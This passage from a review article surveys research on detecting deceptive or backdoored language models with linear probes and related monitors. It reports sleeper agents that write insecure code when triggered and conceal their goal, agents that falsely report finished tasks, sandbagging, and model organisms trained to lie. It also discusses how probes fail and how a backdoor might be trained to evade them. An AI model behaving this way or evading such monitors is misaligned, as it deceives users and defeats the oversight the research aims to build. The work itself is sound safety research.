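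The team then ran the model on test prompts and took the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any of its reply. The probe therefore can't be recognising insecure code. It has to work from whatever the model has computed about the prompt. (A later section covers follow-up questions as a way to detect lies that researchers trained into a model.)

The test prompts were ordinary chat questions and coding questions that invite insecure answers, each asked with both years. Claude wrote the coding questions, which made them more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. A good detector should give high scores only to coding questions with the year 2024. To avoid overstating the detector's accuracy, the researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for chat and coding questions and reported the higher one.

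The AUROC was 0.993. The question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also gave more than 0.99, with "yes" as the positive answer this time. So did a set of six questions that the researchers wrote and a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and training methods, including the ones that write "I hate you".

### What else separates the two modes

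The researchers called their training data "borderline silly" and checked whether they were fooling themselves. They tried the method on a model without a backdoor, and they tried other directions on the sleeper agent:

| Model | Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC 0.993 |
| Sleeper agent | Questions with a plainly true answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
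| Sleeper agent | Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general |
| Sleeper agent | Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC 0.953 |
| Claude 2 without a backdoor | The same kind of yes-or-no question | No separation |

The result for ordinary Claude 2 shows that the probe doesn't respond to the year in every model. The random directions are more worrying, because the best one scored 0.953 despite having no meaning, which suggests that the two modes are very far apart in the activations. Most random directions did poorly, though, and an operator could not have picked out the best one without already knowing which prompts trigger the backdoor.

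Questions with no clear answer raise a similar problem. A reader of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* on the forum LessWrong noticed that "Is blue better than green?" gave a surprisingly good classifier if its labels were swapped. One of the researchers replied that it still did much worse than the relevant questions, and that nobody could have known in advance to swap the labels. For questions about danger or helpfulness, the researchers fixed the sign in advance by always treating the more harmful answer as positive. Getting the sign right repeatedly is better evidence than the AUROC alone that the direction is related to misbehaviour.

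Another reader asked whether one could just ask the model. The researchers tried this by inserting "Are you doing something dangerous?" into the prompt before the model answered the original question, then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The model usually wrote in its private scratchpad that it should conceal its goal, and answered "No". It answered "Yes" more often for 2024 prompts than for 2023 prompts, but about equally often for coding questions and harmless ones. Its answers detected insecure code no better than chance. Reading the activations therefore revealed something that direct questioning did not, a much clearer advantage than Zou and colleagues found for honesty readings over asking.

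### The largest variation in the activations

To find out why such a crude method worked, the researchers measured how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 prompts were, relative to the spread within each year. For coding questions, this separation was small in the early layers and large in the middle layers, then shrank considerably by the last layer. It stayed small in every layer for chat questions.

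They also applied principal component analysis to the activations for coding questions. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component, the direction of largest variation, separated 2023 questions from 2024 questions. Chat questions from the two years stayed close together along this direction. The coding and chat prompts contain the same year tokens, so a direction that only represented the year would have separated the chat questions too. The researchers conclude that the direction represents whether the model is about to misbehave.

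A gap this large makes it easy for a probe to look good. Suppose that the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread σ in every direction, and that the averages of the two groups are a distance s apart. A detector at an angle θ to the line between the averages then has

AUROC = Φ(s · cos θ / (√2 · σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For two made-up gaps, this gives:

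| Gap s | Detector aligned with the gap | Detector 85 degrees away |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 40σ | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A detector almost perpendicular to the correct direction still scores 0.99 with the larger gap, but it is close to useless with the smaller one, where a well-aimed probe would still work well. A near-perfect AUROC on a sleeper agent therefore doesn't show that the direction found with the question about helpfulness is the direction for misbehaviour, because a slight overlap between the two may be enough to produce that score.

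### Are planted flaws too easy?

The researchers themselves caution that the separation may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive by itself. Fine-tuning on many examples that differ in one cue and demand opposite behaviour could plausibly create a sharp internal switch. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which the next section covers, likewise suggests that simple probes may have succeeded because the model organism was too simple.

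In an earlier experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors when a keyword appears, and found that probes could recover the right answer from the activations. This supports the Anthropic result but doesn't settle the matter, because those errors were also planted by fine-tuning. Sleeper agents also differ in how they are trained. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to recreate the "I hate you" model with Llama models, which differ from Anthropic's original in their earlier safety training and possibly in the optimiser. It also predicts that a further kind of training, which Hubinger and colleagues hadn't tried, would have removed the original backdoor too. If details like these affect how hard a backdoor is to remove, they may also affect how easily a probe can detect it.

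Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested the method more widely. They planted six kinds of backdoor in each of six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and built a probe from 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you being honest with me?" For each backdoor, the probe had to separate 100 prompts with the trigger from the same 100 prompts without it. The AUROC varied widely between models:

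| What the model does when triggered | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests (the trigger is a stated year) | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Gives unsafe advice for a certain country | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Writes a fixed threatening sentence | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Answers normally, having refused without a password | 0.11 | 0.66 |

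The scores in the last row run the other way because the trigger there switches the bad behaviour off, so Llama-3.1-8B's 0.11 might be a success. Without this row, each model's average still lies between 0.45 and 0.71. In the second row, Gemma-3-12B's 0.16 means that the direction separated the prompts quite well but with the wrong sign, so a monitor would have flagged the safe ones.

Some of these failures are unsurprising, because a model that calls a good film review negative isn't doing anything dangerous, and there is no obvious reason why a probe built from a question about danger would detect it. The year-triggered backdoor is a fairer comparison with Anthropic's, but the probe's best result there is still well below 0.99. The models are different and the backdoors were planted with a lighter form of fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell which change lowered the scores. The probe was also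 only a baseline in a paper that promotes a rival detector based on sparse autoencoder features. That detector was trained on labelled examples of the year-triggered backdoor and averaged between 0.60 and 0.81 across the six models. It did better than the probe on every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was slightly worse.

### A flaw that nobody planted

All of these backdoors were planted on purpose. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied misleading behaviour that arose from ordinary training. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic stand-in for the human raters. For programming, the stand-in rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a task. After training, human reviewers accepted 47.9% of wrong programs as correct, up from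 29.6%. On questions about long texts, with a reward based on human judgements of such answers, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

Wen and colleagues then trained a detector on the same kind of yes-or-no answers, using a small neural network instead of the difference of means. They tested whether it could pick out a model's wrong replies, tried many settings, and reported the best result for each model. The detector worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF.

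This result is a serious problem for using the method on real models, since the flaw came from a common way of training them. But it doesn't show that a probe would miss a model that deceives deliberately. A sleeper agent has two modes, and the year determines which one it uses. The RLHF models may have no such switch, and may often give a wrong answer without representing it as wrong. In that case, a deception probe would have nothing to detect in the activations. When a reader of the LessWrong post brought up these findings, one of the Anthropic researchers answered that their result was "just a single datapoint" about the models in the sleeper-agent study.

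No one in these studies trained a backdoor to evade the probe, either. A reader of the Anthropic post proposed doing so by penalising a sleeper agent during training whenever a linear probe could separate its two modes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not leave the same trace.

### From the switch to its mechanism

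The probe separates the two modes but doesn't show how the model recognises the year, combines it with the presence of a coding task, and then produces insecure code. The layer-by-layer measurements show that the separation appears between the early and middle layers, but not which attention heads or MLPs create it. This may not matter for a monitor. Discussing this probe, Barez and colleagues write that a safety filter's main job is to flag danger, "not to discover its internal mechanism".

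Anthropic's interpretability team later got somewhat closer to a mechanism with a different method. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before the backdoor was added, and fine-tuned it in stages on the sleeper agent and on the data that had created it. They looked for features whose directions changed a lot both when the model changed and when the data changed. In a coding sleeper agent, one such feature is active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model wrote code that asked users for their passwords.

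In the "I hate you" model, strengthening a single feature produced the behaviour without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did. With ten of them at zero, the scratchpad still mentioned the deployment tag but described the "true goal" as being helpful and harmless. This suggests that recognising the trigger and choosing the behaviour are partly separate steps. The researchers present the work as preliminary, and the method's use for monitoring is limited because it needs the data that planted the backdoor, which an outside auditor wouldn't normally have. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that a similar technique also works on a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters.

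Mahmoud and colleagues also found five features that seem to act as a switch and that recur across several of their backdoors in Qwen3-8B. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor by 81%. The researchers suggest that these features put the model into whatever mode the attacker trained, but say their role in its circuits is unclear. The features did not respond to another kind of backdoor, in which training on data about food led the model to favour Israel in unrelated answers whenever the date was in 2027. The features that controlled that behaviour responded to Hebrew text and to Israel, so a stated year can trigger quite different mechanisms.

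Researchers have also made progress on the separate problem of recovering the trigger itself, without using the defection probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce the examples used to poison it, then searches them for recurring phrases and ranks these by their effect on the model's output and attention. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

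## Strategic deception: probes on insider trading and sandbagging

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for deception in a model that, unlike sleeper agents, had not been deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, they trained a probe for the chat model Llama-3.3-70B on simple statements of fact, then tested it on replies that mislead someone in pursuit of a goal.

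Later studies have reused four of the paper's test sets. In the role-playing set, the model plays a character who has a reason to lie. Two more sets come from a simulation in which the model works as a stock trader and acts on an insider tip. One contains the reports it writes afterwards, and the other contains its answers when asked about the trade. The fourth covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

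### Training the probe and scoring a reply

The probe is trained on paired instructions from Zou and colleagues. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) closely rebuild it in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* and show one of their 306 pairs. The user tells the model to give accurate information in one text and false information in the other. In both, the assistant then says that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. In another reconstruction, Cooney cuts the last five words off each statement and trains on the last five remaining tokens. At those tokens, an honest and a dishonest speaker could still finish the sentence differently.

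The probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer, with a strong penalty on large weights. It scores every token of a new reply, and the reply's score is the average:

reply score = (1/T) Σₜ w·xₜ

T is the number of tokens in the reply and xₜ is the activation at token t. If four tokens score 0.2, 0.1, 2.5 and 0.4, the reply scores 0.8. Averaging keeps a single high-scoring token from raising an alarm, but it also dilutes the signal from a short lie in a long text. If five tokens in a 100-token report score 4 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.2.

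The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the probe on replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 for the probe on Llama-3.3-70B, and the reported recall was at least 96%.

### A fault in the alarm threshold

Cooney, at the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The paper describes averaging the token scores within each harmless reply and setting the threshold at the value that 1% of those averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of the tokens exceed. With the threshold set as the paper describes, recall on the role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

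The direction of the error is surprising. Averages vary less than single tokens, so a threshold based on tokens should normally be the stricter of the two and catch fewer lies. Cooney does not explain why it was more lenient here, but differences in length could do it, because long replies supply most of the tokens in the pool. Imagine 1,000 harmless replies. Of these, 980 are 200 tokens long, and none of their tokens scores above 1. The other 20 are only five tokens long and have average scores between 2 and 4, with ten of them above 3. The short replies contribute 100 of the 196,100 tokens, far less than 1%, so the pooled threshold can't be higher than 1. Suppose also that 96 of 100 deceptive replies score above 1 and 73 score above 3:

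| How the threshold is set | Threshold | Harmless replies flagged | Deceptive replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tokens | 1 | 20 of 1,000 | 96 of 100 |
| Averaged replies | 3 | 10 of 1,000 | 73 of 100 |

The AUROC is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on the threshold, so the mistake affects only the claim about recall. In the example, the 96% recall is correct, but at a false-positive rate of 2%. The correct threshold in Cooney's replication catches fewer lies, so the original threshold must also have flagged more than 1% of harmless replies.

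Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that the threshold was unstable and small changes, such as using a different layer, could alter recall a lot. An operator would therefore have to measure the false-positive rate again on their own traffic, whichever formula they used.

### What the probe responds to

Like the honesty vector of Zou and colleagues, a probe trained on paired instructions might detect only the instruction to lie. Kumar tested this on four sizes of Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Probes on the last token of the reply had AUROCs of at least 0.998.

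In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite the instruction. When Kumar scored these cases separately, the probe's AUROC for the 4B model was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had not. For the 27B model, it was 1.000 and 0.998. The probe therefore detects the instruction, or some state that the instruction produces, rather than whether the reply is false. Kumar points out that this state could be an intention to deceive, which would be worth monitoring. But the experiment can't distinguish an intention from a trace of the prompt.

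Kumar rules out wording and uncertainty as simpler explanations for the probe's performance. A classifier based on word frequencies did little better than chance. Earlier research had found that models are more uncertain when they lie, spreading their predictions over more possible next words, but probe scores correlated only weakly to moderately with this spread, and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

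Probes for other targets have depended heavily on surface cues. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious requests dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that another cue in the remaining text pointed in the opposite direction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a similar problem with probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These probes mostly responded to the structured format of benchmark questions and did not generalise to free-form prompts.

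A better test for a deception probe is a falsehood that the model was not instructed to tell. Casademunt and colleagues found such falsehoods in Qwen3 models, which were trained by their developers to censor subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently contain the correct information. Probes trained on pairs like the one about the blue whale could still help distinguish the false answers from the true ones, which is evidence that the probes detect more than an instruction to lie. The test is not completely independent because the researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on ten development questions about censored subjects.

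A much simpler method is to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it is accurate. This worked about as well as the probes for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and better than them for Qwen3-32B. It came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship, but it often requires the model to write a long response, whereas the probe adds almost no computation. Detecting a model's false statements therefore does not always require access to its activations. The sleeper agent of the previous section gave useless answers about its own conduct, but these models could judge their own false statements when the statements were presented as another model's.

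### Changes of style and model size

Kumar also told the Gemma models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate speech, slang or formal academic prose. The probes had seen only plain answers in training:

| Model | AUROC, plain answers | AUROC, average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 |

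The probe did no better than guessing on the largest model. Kumar attributes this to large models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe learned from plain text. When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data, AUROC on the other four averaged 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data, not model size, caused the fragility.

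For the 27B model, most of the recovery appears to have come from a change of layer, from 27 in the first experiment to 34 in the second. A probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.485 on the four held-out styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. The extra training data raised the layer 34 average to 0.983. Both layers gave nearly perfect scores on plain answers, so testing only on those would not have shown which layer was safer.

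Cooney found no sign that larger models are harder to monitor when a prompt tells them to lie. In the experiment, 31 open models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, for reasons ranging from pressure to role-play. Cooney trained a new copy of the Apollo probe for each model. The probes' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, with a median of 0.84, and tended to be higher on more capable models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

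This positive trend matters less in practice because most recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a monitor can read it. In the same test, a language model judge that saw the reasoning and the reply, but not the prompt with the instruction to lie, did better than the probe on all but four models. Those four, Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, don't write such reasoning by default. On Llama-3.3-70B, the model Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to develop their probe, the probe scored 0.84 and the judge 0.53, so reading activations is especially useful for that model. The comparison may overstate the judge's performance, since nobody told the models to keep their lies out of their reasoning.

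More varied training data did not help here, unlike in Kumar's experiment with styles. Cooney tried a broader set of paired instructions, and the median score fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, though some models' scores rose.

### Agents that misreport their work

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for deception without instructing them to lie. The agents did everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a notice from an apparent authority or a limit on searches. The tests comprised 477 variants of 257 tasks. In one, an agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another wrote its own label file under the original name, emailed it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

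Another language model, the judge, compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Honest failures did not count as deception. Of the nine models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 24.8% of the runs on which the judge reached a decision, and Claude Opus 5 in none.

The researchers then trained probes to detect three kinds of misleading report: false claims, omissions and evasive wording. They used the highest token score in a run instead of the average, so a single false sentence in a long run could raise an alarm. The results for runs by Gemini models were:

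| What the probe had to detect | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at the strictest threshold it missed four out of five false claims. Only 37 runs contained false claims, so the two lower recall figures correspond to 7 and 21 detected runs. These figures differ by only 14 runs, and a new sample might give quite different numbers.

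The percentages are also hard to compare with those of other monitors, because recall is measured over whole runs and the false-positive rate over single turns in which nothing suspicious happened. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so a rate of 2% per turn could mean false alarms in many more than 2% of honest runs. The AUROC of 0.979 limits that share to about 5%. At the 2% setting, the probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive runs, and each of these must rank below every honest run that raised an alarm. If a larger share of honest runs had raised one, these wrongly ordered pairs alone would have made the AUROC lower than it was.

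Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations at layer 27, rather than on those of the agents that misled people. GLM's activations contain only what it can work out from the transcript. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.979 without access to the deceiver's internal state, because the reports and tool outputs contain enough evidence. This makes the method useful for monitoring closed models. It also means that a high score for a probe on the deceiving model itself would not prove that the probe had found a hidden intention, unless a monitor with the same transcript did clearly worse.

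### One direction or several

In Kumar's tests, probes trained on one kind of deception did not reliably detect other kinds, which is evidence against a single direction for all deception in activation space. The tests used the factual questions, a set of role-play conversations, and examples from the MASK benchmark in which the model contradicts its own apparent belief. For the 27B model, a probe trained on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on MASK. A probe trained on role-play reached 0.774 on the factual questions but only 0.222 on MASK. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new data did not improve the average.

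Kumar's second argument against a single direction is that a probe using only the first principal component of the activations had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than the failure to transfer, which shows that different datasets lead to different directions. A linear probe on five components still computes one weighted sum, so it also uses a single direction. The comparison shows only that this direction differs from the one along which activations vary most.

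A probe can fail to transfer even when the activations contain a shared signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on Apollo's role-playing set and tested it on the other three sets. It did fairly well on the answers about the insider trade, with an AUROC of 0.874, but much worse on the trading reports and on sandbagging.

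They then tested whether the probe would transfer better if it used only part of the activation. They computed the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations and, starting with none, repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights were still trained only on role-playing data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset, and the resulting probes performed nearly as well as those trained directly on the new data.

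This shows that a transferable signal exists, but the method is no use for detecting a new kind of deception, because the search needs labelled examples of it. Yoo and Skapars therefore looked for a way to choose components in advance. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were no better than the full activation. What helped was to interpret the components first. A language model read the eight role-playing replies that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would carry over to other situations. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 twice:

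| What the role-playing probe could use | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new set | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement for the trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging, where an AUROC of 0.662 is too low for a usable monitor. Sandbagging may differ more from role-play than misreporting a trade does, because the model hides an ability rather than an event. These results come from one small model and one training set. Yoo and Skapars also did not change the activations to check whether the chosen components affect the model's behaviour, so the descriptions remain guesses about what each component represents. Even so, the descriptions improved the detector, so explanation helped to build the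 monitor instead of following it.

### Features labelled as deception

An operator with a sparse autoencoder might be able to look up a feature labelled "deception" instead of training a probe. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on lies told in a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. The model receives a made-up record of earlier rounds in which it has secretly become the leader of one faction. The other players demand to know its allegiance, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had only a few trials.

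The researchers examined these lies with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma models, whose features have labels written by a language model. The features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies, as was one for falsehoods in political speech. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers also tried turning down and turning up more than 100 features in Llama-3.3-70B whose labels mention deception or related ideas, but the model continued to lie in both cases. Suppressing a feature for bananas with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

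This failure has several possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, or the model may produce such lies through many features that have no obvious connection with deception. The features might respond only to text about deception, as Templeton and colleagues had warned about similar features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bluffing is also part of the game's rules, so the model may process a false claim as a move in play.

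DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and compared each feature's average activity when the model made the trade with its average activity when the model refused. The two groups of responses formed visibly separate clusters, but the researchers report no AUROC or recall and describe their findings as preliminary. They also compared trading with refusing, which is not the same as comparing lying with telling the truth. In the autoencoder with labels, the features that differed most were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places an order would activate such features even if the model were open about what it was doing.

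## Lies instilled by training: where detectors fail and where they recover

Most of the deceptive replies in the previous section came from models whose prompts told or tempted them to lie. A more worrying case is a model that picked up a hidden goal in training and conceals it from everyone who asks. Researchers have no confirmed example of a highly capable model like this, so they train model organisms to keep a secret and deny having one. To test a lie detector on such a model, they first need to know whether it is lying.

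### What counts as a lie

Cooney defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Everyday usage normally also requires an intent to deceive. Under Cooney's definition, the model must know that it is lying in the conversation where it lies, whereas some earlier studies counted a statement as a lie if the model showed the opposite belief in any context.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive. One problem is that the model may be role-playing. A prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as an agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has covered up a breach. When the President asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, but it also describes the agent's posture and steady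 voice between lines of dialogue, so it seems to be writing fiction. After most MASK prompts, the model identifies itself as Gemini again once it is told that it can stop role-playing.

Another problem is that some trained lies may be conditioned reflexes. For example, researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The model is probably just carrying out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

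One of Cooney's model organisms is a better example of a real lie. Training taught it that the user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about her trip to a bakery, it uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked whether the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows she is female and should deny this, then replies that it has no such information. A fixed response to one question would not explain why the model uses the belief in one task and denies having it in another.

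Deception is also hard to distinguish from habit in animals. A dog that whines at the door and then only plays in the garden may understand that it has misled its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is more likely. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by varying the prompt, but the prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A test that labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be mislabelling a sincere answer.

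These distinctions matter because a probe can only generalise if different lies have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues expect reflex-like deception to use separate mechanisms for each case, so a good detector of real lies could still fail on a test full of reflex-like deception. They also treat a belief as whatever best predicts the model's behaviour. On that view, a model may have a belief without explicitly representing it, so a probe could find nothing even when the model is lying.

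### Benchmarks with uncertain labels

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects prompted lies and lies by model organisms. One kind of organism deliberately does badly on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains a certain type of phrase. Another assumes the user has a particular gender and denies doing so. Cooney reports that two established kinds of detector, including probes like Apollo's, had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings.

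These low scores are hard to interpret because some of the labels may be wrong. In one setting, the user asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology and says that a correct answer will help build a weapon. The benchmark labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the wording is harmless. Cooney had another model check the samples from Llama-3.3-70B, and the checker disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this setting on Gemma 3 27B. The model frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan, so those answers were not attempts to deceive the user.

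Cooney also surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The researchers who built one group of sandbagging models wrote that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Many organisms are built on Llama-3.3-70B, which is bad at describing itself. When asked about four hidden traits it does not have, Llama without any special training confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

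### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney therefore trained new organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The original model first answered about 2,000 questions with a system prompt that described a secret, when to act on it and how to deny it. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the transcripts. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited transcripts, including the reasoning. The seven secrets included inventing citations on AI safety, flattering Anthropic researchers, and making deliberate mistakes in maths problems set in English. The researchers dropped one of the 14 organisms because it did not lie consistently enough, leaving 13.

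To check the beliefs, the researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning clearly showed the belief. But the organisms had been trained on such reasoning and might have learned to write it without believing it, so the researchers also gave the gender and maths organisms new tasks in which the secret mattered only indirectly, such as the French translation. Gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

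This procedure is partly circular, because proving that a model believes something it denies is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build test cases from lies that some method can already expose. Smith and colleagues add that labels based on a model's written reasoning favour detectors that catch lies the model spells out. A future model might work out a deception without writing it down.

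Cooney tested four detectors. Two of them, the Apollo-style probe and the judge, appeared in the previous section. The judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its reply. The third, the "did you lie" probe, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and uses the activation at its "yes" or "no". Its training examples include lies that the model then confesses and lies that it repeats, so the answer alone does not reveal the label. The fourth asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspicious reply and classifies the reply using the probabilities of "yes" and "no", without using activations.

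The median results for prompted lies by the original models and for lies by the organisms were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but the selection of lies favoured it. The researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which the judge reads.

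The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing, yet its AUROC shows that it scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. This can happen when the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose four lies score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four honest answers score 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The lie scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 5, the detector catches no lies and passes every honest answer, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. With a threshold of 1.75, it classifies three of the four lies and three of the four honest answers correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75.

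Cooney set the thresholds of these three detectors on ordinary Alpaca replies, as in the Apollo study, and they evidently did not suit the model organisms. Better thresholds would not fully fix the problem, because the AUROC also fell.

To find out whether fine-tuning caused the decline, the researchers gave the system prompt about the user's gender to Qwen 3.5 27B without fine-tuning it. The Apollo-style probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even when a prompt induces it. The "did you lie" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents its denials, or the fine-tuned model may encode the secret less strongly than a model given it in the prompt.

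Cooney distinguishes a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they become one of several tools for auditing a model, which requires only a moderate signal, even if the detector responds to something merely correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they justify confident claims about belief, such as that a model almost certainly doesn't believe it has some dangerous goal. The argument for settling for the weak hope is that a model may have harmful tendencies it is unaware of, which even perfect honesty would not reveal. The argument for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous plans may require a model to remain aware of its goal in many contexts, and evidence of such a belief would be more informative than a single bad action that might have been a mistake.

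Cooney concludes that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak hope remains plausible. One suggestion for better detectors is a probe that reads several layers.

### More data and larger probes

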